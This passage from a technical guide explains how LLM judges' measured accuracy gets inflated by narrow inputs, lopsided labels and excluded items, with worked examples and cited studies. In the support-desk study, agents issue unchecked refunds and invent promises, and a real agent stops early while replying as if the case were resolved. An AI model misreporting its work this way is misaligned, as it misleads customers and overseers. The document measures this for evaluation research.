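
The test contains 343 formulas. The models' accuracy and F1 scores on them imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 16 correct formulas and CompassVerifier about 86. GPT-4.1 must therefore have rejected at least 70 correct formulas, the same fault that makes text comparison unreliable. Newer judges would probably do better. GPT-4.1 might also do better if it could reason first, since Liu and colleagues asked for a verdict straight away.

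Liu and colleagues also trained a small model on mathematics problems, using different graders to decide which of its answers to reward. When trained with Math-Verify, a rule-based program for comparing formulas, the model scored 63.1% on a standard mathematics test. It scored 82.2% when trained with CompassVerifier-7B and 81.6% with Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose model. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher scores to more precise rewards. If they are right, Math-Verify's perfect consistency did not make up for the correct answers it failed to recognize.

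### Dividing criteria between code and a model

An evaluator can sort her criteria by asking what fact would settle each one and where that fact is stored. If an application records it, code can read it directly. If it appears only in the assistant's reply but has one right value, a model can extract the value and code can compare it. If no single fact settles the question, as with politeness, she needs a model judge or a person. For the travel assistant, the division might look like this:

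| Criterion | Evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's trip is to a capital city | Booking record | Code |
| The stated limit is correct | Reply, booking record, policy table | A model extracts the figure and code compares it |
| The reply explains the capital-city rule when it applies | Reply, booking record | Code decides whether the rule applies, and a model decides whether the reply explains it |
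| The reply is clear and polite | Reply | A model |

The share of criteria that code can handle varies widely. Code could handle 99% of the goals in TIMEWARP, most of which have short factual answers, but none of the 75 sub-criteria in Han and Kim's experiment, which offered only four automated checks.

Using a model to extract the figure brings back some variation between runs. But the evaluator can check an extracted figure against the reply at a glance, which is much easier than checking a verdict on the whole answer. She can reduce the variation by using code to extract the figure when the reply follows a known pattern and calling the model only when it doesn't. Even an elaborate program like Kumar and colleagues' evidence graph, which had matched a model judge on other answers, can fail on paraphrased ones.

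Before relying on the code, the evaluator should test it on answers whose verdicts she knows, as Ishmam and Marino did. For a trip to Paris, these could include "€180", "one hundred and eighty euros", a reply that gives no figure, and a reply that says the usual limit is 150 but rises to 180 in capital cities. The simple program that takes the first number after "limit" would take 150 from the last reply and mark this correct answer wrong.

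She can then run the checker and a judge on the same sample of real replies and look at every disagreement. She should also read some replies on which they agree, including some that both passed, to catch mistakes that both make.

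## How narrow inputs can inflate a judge's measured accuracy

If an evaluator narrows the test sample or its labels along with the judge's input, the judge's measured accuracy can be higher than its accuracy in use.

### When the input loses a decisive fact

Suppose a program selects the policy sentences that the judge sees for each hotel answer, and it keeps the decisive facts for a share c of the answers. If the judge has an accuracy of a on those answers and g on the rest, its overall accuracy is

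ca + (1 − c)g

With c = 0.8, a = 0.98 and g = 0.5, the judge's overall accuracy is 0.884. But its measured accuracy will be 0.98 if the test covers only answers whose extracts kept the relevant facts. An evaluator can accidentally run such a test, for example by discarding items whose extracts look incomplete. Measured accuracy can also be 0.98 on the full set if the people who label the answers see only the extracts, because they will miss the same facts as the judge.

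A g of 0.5 assumes that the judge guesses when a fact is missing. The judge would do much worse if the missing fact were the exception for capital cities, because the general sentence would lead it to fail correct answers of 180 and pass incorrect ones of 150. Suppose a fifth of the answers concern trips to capitals. If the judge applies the general sentence properly 98% of the time, it will grade only 2% of these answers correctly, and its overall accuracy will be 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.788.

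If the same judge is right 90% of the time when it reads the whole policy, the extract improves on this only when

c > (0.90 − g) / (a − g)

To avoid making the judge less accurate, the extract has to keep the decisive facts for at least 83% of answers if the judge guesses on the rest, and for at least 92% if the judge follows the general sentence instead. If the extract keeps them for only 80%, the judge becomes less accurate in both cases, although the faulty test shows a gain of eight points.

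In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) measured such a loss using internet standards. These standards appear in numbered documents called RFCs, and a public index records which RFCs have replaced others. Judges checked answers that cited an RFC as the current one on a given date. They saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new RFCs, usually with one line from a record of replacements. The researchers deleted half of the 48 replacements from that record, so the line wrongly described 24 replaced RFCs as "in force". The table shows how many outdated citations each judge caught.

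| Judge | Replacement in the record (of 24) | Replacement deleted (of 24) | Same 24 deleted cases, judged without the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 | 0 | 13 |

An evaluator who tested Gemini only on replacements in the record would report that it caught all 24, but it caught just 25 of all 48 replacements. A program that looked up each citation in the same damaged record would have caught 24. The last column shows that Gemini could usually infer the replacement from the two documents, but it stopped doing so when a short, authoritative line contradicted them.

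Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, raised Gemini's catches only from 1 to 6 of the 24. Warning it that the record was incomplete raised them to 22. But Gemini then flagged 6 of 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced, the same number as when it had no record. The warning seems to have made it disregard the record, even where the record was right. With the same warning, Gemma caught only 5 of the 24.

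Shah and colleagues also let the judges report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini reported one in 14 of the 24 deleted cases, but no other judge did so in more than 3. Adding a verdict such as "cannot tell" may therefore help with some judges but not others.

### Flagging records whose faults are invisible

A judge can also get credit in a test for finding faults that its input doesn't show. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated support desk for refund requests. A scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy and checks eligibility. It then refunds the authorised amount or refers the case to someone else, and replies to the customer.

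The test set contains 400 records, of which 100 are faultless and 300 have one fault each. A program makes each faulty record by changing one step of a faultless one and replaying the result, so the labels are exact. The desk's software doesn't enforce the procedure, so it will issue a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility.

Two judges and a rule engine with eight rules checked each record. Both judges used the model Qwen2.5 14B. One saw only the request and the final reply, while the other saw every step and was instructed to check each one. The table gives the share of faulty records that each judge and the rule engine flagged (its recall).

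| Fault (50 records each) | Changes the reply? | Rule engine | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% | 100% | 96% |
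| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0% | 50% | 18% |

The reply-only judge can't have detected any of the wrong refunds, even though it appears to catch three-quarters of them. The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same input as for the faultless record. It gave the same verdict on both.

Mohammadi exposes this with paired discrimination, the flag rate on faulty records minus the flag rate on the faultless records they came from. If a judge flags only the faulty record in b of n pairs, and only the faultless one in d pairs, its paired discrimination is

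(b − d) / n

For the reply-only judge, this difference is zero on all four faults that leave the reply unchanged. On invented promises, the judge flagged only the faulty record in 10 of 50 pairs and only the faultless one in 2, a difference of 0.16. Most of its 50% recall on this fault therefore came from replies it would have flagged even without the invented promise.

The judge's recall varied between types of fault because it tended to flag certain kinds of reply whether or not they contained a fault. It flagged 13 of 17 faultless full-price refunds, but none of 50 faultless refusals, in which the deadline had passed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Skipped eligibility checks and wrong amounts occurred only in replies that gave a refund, which the judge often flagged anyway. When Mohammadi reran the judge on a newer version of the software that runs the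 model, its recall on the four types of fault fell to between 20% and 26%, while its paired discrimination stayed at zero.

A third judge, using Llama 3.1 8B, had 99% recall because it flagged 397 of the 400 records as faulty, including every faultless one. Since three-quarters of the records were faulty, it still had an F1 score of 0.85. Some programs in *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of checkers written by language models, also rejected every test case, and these accounted for 88% to 96% of the false rejections. Such a program would score 100% on a test without correct items, because it rejects every faulty one.

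The step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 faultless records, but 100 records are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% interval. At that rate, if 5% of real cases were faulty, nearly half of the judge's flags could be false alarms.

The judge also missed most invented promises, even though it had the evidence to reject them. The program used four such sentences. The judge caught the one about an apology voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. One reply claimed the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record, and the judge passed it with a stated confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it.

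The rule engine missed these promises because none of its rules checked the reply. It missed the repeated order lookup because no rule required the steps in a particular order. Mohammadi later wrote a rule requiring a set order, and it caught all 50 cases without flagging any faultless record. But when a model replaced the scripted agent, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 records that the original rules had passed. It followed the script too closely to allow for other reasonable ways of handling the requests.

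### Separating the input from the instruction

The reply-only and step-checking judges also had different instructions, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference in their results came from the input. Mohammadi therefore tested all four combinations of input and instructions, using the same output format for each. These runs included the faultless version of every faulty record.

| The judge sees | The judge's task | Faultless records flagged | Paired discrimination: reply unchanged | Paired discrimination: reply changed |
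|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Telling the judge to check each step didn't help it find hidden faults when it couldn't see the steps. When it could see them, it found most of the faults even when asked to judge only the reply. It flagged all 100 refunds that were wrong or unchecked, but only 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. When told to check each step, it flagged the repeated lookups too.

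Neither change solved the problem of invented promises, where paired discrimination ranged from 0.14 to 0.26. Asking the judge separately whether the record supports each claim in the reply might work better, but Mohammadi didn't test this. The exact figures apply to one simulated desk and one fairly small model, but paired discrimination should be zero for any judge that sees only identical inputs.

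### When most items are good

If 97% of items are good, a judge that passes everything is 97% accurate but has a kappa of 0.

Splitting a rubric into separate criteria can make the labels more lopsided. Suppose 40% of answers each break exactly one of 20 criteria, and the rest break none. A judge that passes everything labels 60% of the answers correctly, but 98% of the individual criteria. An evaluator who switches from scoring whole answers to scoring criteria could therefore report a large improvement even if the judge never finds a fault.

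In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined a commercial language-model evaluator's verdicts on test questions that language models had written for English classes. The evaluator passed 97.8% of the 9,074 questions in the final production run. The researchers then gave 390 of the questions to three other judges. They drew 300 at random, which included 6 that the evaluator had rejected. Because a random sample contains so few rejections, they added 90 more rejected questions, for a total of 96.

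The table compares the judges with the evaluator. The fourth column applies the judges' rates on the sample to a set in which the evaluator passes 97.8% of questions. The third, fourth and last columns are derived from the study's counts.

| Judge | Evaluator's rejections also rejected | Evaluator's passes also passed | Agreement at a 97.8% pass rate | Kappa, adjusted to production | Balanced accuracy |
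|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes | 0% | 100% | 97.8% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.3% | 99.7% | 97.7% | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.4% | 92.9% | 91.6% | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 0.13 | 0.71 |

Qwen accepted 99.7% of the 300 random questions and rejected only 8 of the 96 questions that the evaluator had rejected. It would still have the highest agreement with the evaluator of the three judges, and a judge that passed every question would agree slightly more often. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero for such a judge. But it differs little among the three real judges, because rejecting many questions that the evaluator passed also lowers kappa for Gemini and GPT-5.1.

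Those extra rejections may be right. The evaluator is itself a language model, and no person labelled the questions, so the table measures agreement rather than accuracy. Gemini and GPT-5.1 both rejected 9.9% of the fill-in-the-blank questions that the evaluator had passed. Their most common complaint about such questions was that the answer key left out acceptable answers.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend using the measure in the last column to choose between judges. This measure carries the same information as Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. J resembles paired discrimination, except that the faultless items need not be versions of the faulty ones.

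Their reasoning concerns judges that compare models. If a share x of a model's answers are faulty, a judge with recall r and false-alarm rate f will flag a share

rx + f(1 − x)

Suppose a judge flags a share r of faulty answers and a share f of sound ones, so that its J is r − f. If two models' true rates of faulty answers differ by 10 points, the measured rates will differ by J × 10 points. With a J of 0.5, the measured difference is half the real one. A judge that passes every answer has a J of 0, so the measured difference between any two models is zero.

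In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 items were violations. The first judge caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second was more accurate (90% against 85%), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75) and is the better choice for comparing models. An evaluator who had to review every flag by hand might prefer the second, because the first judge's 16 extra catches came with 64 extra false alarms.

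The choice of measure also matters in another experiment by Chen, Lin and colleagues, who trained a smaller model to copy the evaluator's verdicts. The first version agreed with the evaluator on 93.4% of questions, almost the same as if it had passed every one (93.3%), and caught 8.3% of the evaluator's rejections. The third version caught 63.1%, but its agreement fell to 73.9%. The researchers conclude that training improved discrimination only at first, because F1 stayed at 0.25 from the second version to the third. However, J, calculated from their figures, rose from 0.08 to 0.18 and then 0.38. Some of that rise could come from the model rejecting more often rather than judging better, and 85% of the third version's rejections were false alarms. Still, picking the version with the highest agreement would have meant picking the one that caught the fewest rejections.

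### Leaving out disputed items

An evaluator can also make a judge look more accurate by excluding the items it judges badly. In *A Reproducible Semantic Benchmark for Multivendor DSM-to-CLI Translation* (Menezes, Bitzki and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote configuration commands for Cisco, Huawei and Arista network devices, and three model judges voted on whether each configuration met its specification. Of 750 runs, 667 produced valid verdicts.

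In 183 of these, one judge reported a structural fault and the other two voted "correct". The researchers calculated agreement with and without these cases.

| | All valid runs | Without the 183 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 667 | 483 |
| Split votes | 225 | 41 |
| Kappa, all devices | −0.077 | 0.197 |
| Kappa, Cisco | −0.109 | 1.000 |
| Kappa, Huawei | −0.046 | 0.134 |

(Subtracting 183 from 667 gives 484, a figure that also appears in the paper.)

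Menezes and colleagues prefer the smaller set because, they say, the excluded cases are disagreements about categories, and they wanted to measure disagreement about whether a configuration was correct. But a judge that reports a structural fault doesn't consider the configuration correct, and the benchmark lists structural faults as a type of failure.

The paper's other reason is that the negative kappas come from lopsided labels, which do lower kappa, as in the earlier examples. If every split vote was two against one, two judges agreed on about 78% of the full set, slightly less than the 79% implied for chance. Without the disputed cases, they agreed on 94%, compared with 93% for chance. This rise in chance agreement means that the labels had become more lopsided, although the paper attributes part of the improvement to a better balance of labels.

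The low kappa also reflects a real problem, because a panel like this is meant to identify faulty configurations and the judges hardly ever agreed on which ones were faulty. The panel's combined verdict was a fail in only 12 of the 667 runs. If the majority decided the verdict, then in at least 213 of the 225 split votes one judge rejected a configuration that the other two accepted.

The perfect kappa for Cisco doesn't measure anything. The panel rejected no Cisco configuration, and the exclusion removed all 69 split votes. Every remaining vote must have been "correct", so kappa is undefined, as it is for two judges that give every answer the same score.

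Menezes and colleagues report both sets of results, so readers can see the effect. They also excluded 17 runs in which one judge returned a login error, and they had a better reason to do so, because a login error isn't evidence about the configuration. But excluding items because the judges disagreed removes disagreements that a measure of agreement should count.

### Sharing the labeller's criteria with the judge

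Agreement can also rise because the judge and the labeller use the same criteria. Chen, Lin and colleagues avoided this by writing their own rubric for the three extra judges instead of giving them the commercial evaluator's criteria. If they had shared those criteria, a flaw in them could have led all the judges to the same wrong verdict. Their agreement would then have shown only that they had interpreted the criteria in the same way, as with judges that agree with each other but not with people.

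A judge often needs the labeller's criteria, though. If the policy's author decides that any departure from the limit is a failure, the judge should be given this rule both in the test and in use. Information about how the test's faults were made is different, because the judge won't have it for real faults.

Mohammadi's judges had a list of all six fault types. The list's example of using the wrong tool was looking up the order again instead of the refund policy, which is the same fault the program inserted. The step-checking judge's perfect results may therefore overstate how well it would find unlisted faults.

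A small test with real agent behaviour gives some reason for concern. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests itself, and automatic checks found faults in 13 of the records. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge had "premature stop" on its list but flagged only 6 of them, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that the program had inserted. In the 7 it missed, the reply read as if the agent had resolved the case, which never happened in the inserted cases. Thirteen records are too few for a precise estimate, and the same model acted as both agent and judge.

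### Designing a fair test

To test a narrow input fairly, an evaluator should give the judge the same items twice, once with the full material and once with the narrow version, and keep the model, criterion, instruction and output format the same. Kumar and colleagues' comparisons of judges with and without the source are a useful example. If the evaluator also wants to change the instruction, she should test all four combinations of input and instruction, as Mohammadi did.

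People should label the items from the full material, without seeing the extract or the judge's verdict. For the hotel answers, they would need the whole policy and the booking. If the evaluator makes the faults herself, she already knows the labels, but she should include some faults that the judge's instructions don't describe.

She should pair each faulty item with one that is identical except for the fault, and report how often the judge flags each kind. Shah and colleagues used two further kinds of correct answer to expose shortcuts. The first cited the same old document on a date before it was replaced. This would catch a judge that objects to every old citation, which a 32-billion-parameter model in their pilot study came very close to doing. The second cited an old document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

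They also counted a catch only if the judge gave the right reason. With no record line, Claude Opus 4.5 complained about 19 of 48 correct answers that cited the current document, but never claimed that the document was out of date. Counting any complaint as a flag would have treated these complaints as mistakes about whether the document was current.

Comparing two inputs on the same items also requires enough items, because only those whose verdicts change can show which input is better. If all the changes go in the same direction, it takes six to reach the usual 5% significance level. An evaluator who expects the narrow input to change one verdict in 20 would therefore need well over 100 items.

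Every item should stay in the count, including those with no usable verdict. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of 900 items, and the evaluator has excluded another 100 because they had no usable verdict. The judge's accuracy on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%, depending on how many of the excluded items it would have judged correctly. Reporting that range shows how much the exclusions could matter.

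The evaluator should also score the extraction separately, checking how often the narrow input contains every fact the labellers needed. She can then run the judge on extracts corrected by a person. If accuracy rises, the extraction is at fault. Otherwise, the judge is misusing facts it already has, as Mohammadi's judge did with invented promises.

The next table applies this design to 200 invented pairs of hotel answers, in which one answer gives the correct limit and the other a wrong one. In 40 of the pairs, the employee is travelling to a capital city and the extract leaves out the exception. The table uses the rates assumed at the start of this section.

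| Input | Pairs tested | Wrong limits flagged | Correct limits flagged | Paired discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy | All 200 | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 90% |
| Extract | Only the 160 whose facts it kept | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 98% |
| Extract | All 200 | 79% | 21% | 0.58 | 79% |
| Extract with the exception restored | All 200 | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 98% |

An evaluator who compared only the first two rows would switch to the extract and end up with a worse judge. Seeing the third row would keep her from switching, and the fourth shows that she could keep the narrow input if she fixed the extraction.

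Half of the answers in this test are wrong, which is probably far more than in real use. If only 3% of real answers were wrong, the judge in the last row would correctly flag about 29 of every 1,000 answers and wrongly flag about 19. Even with 98% accuracy and the right evidence, about two in five of its flags would be false alarms.
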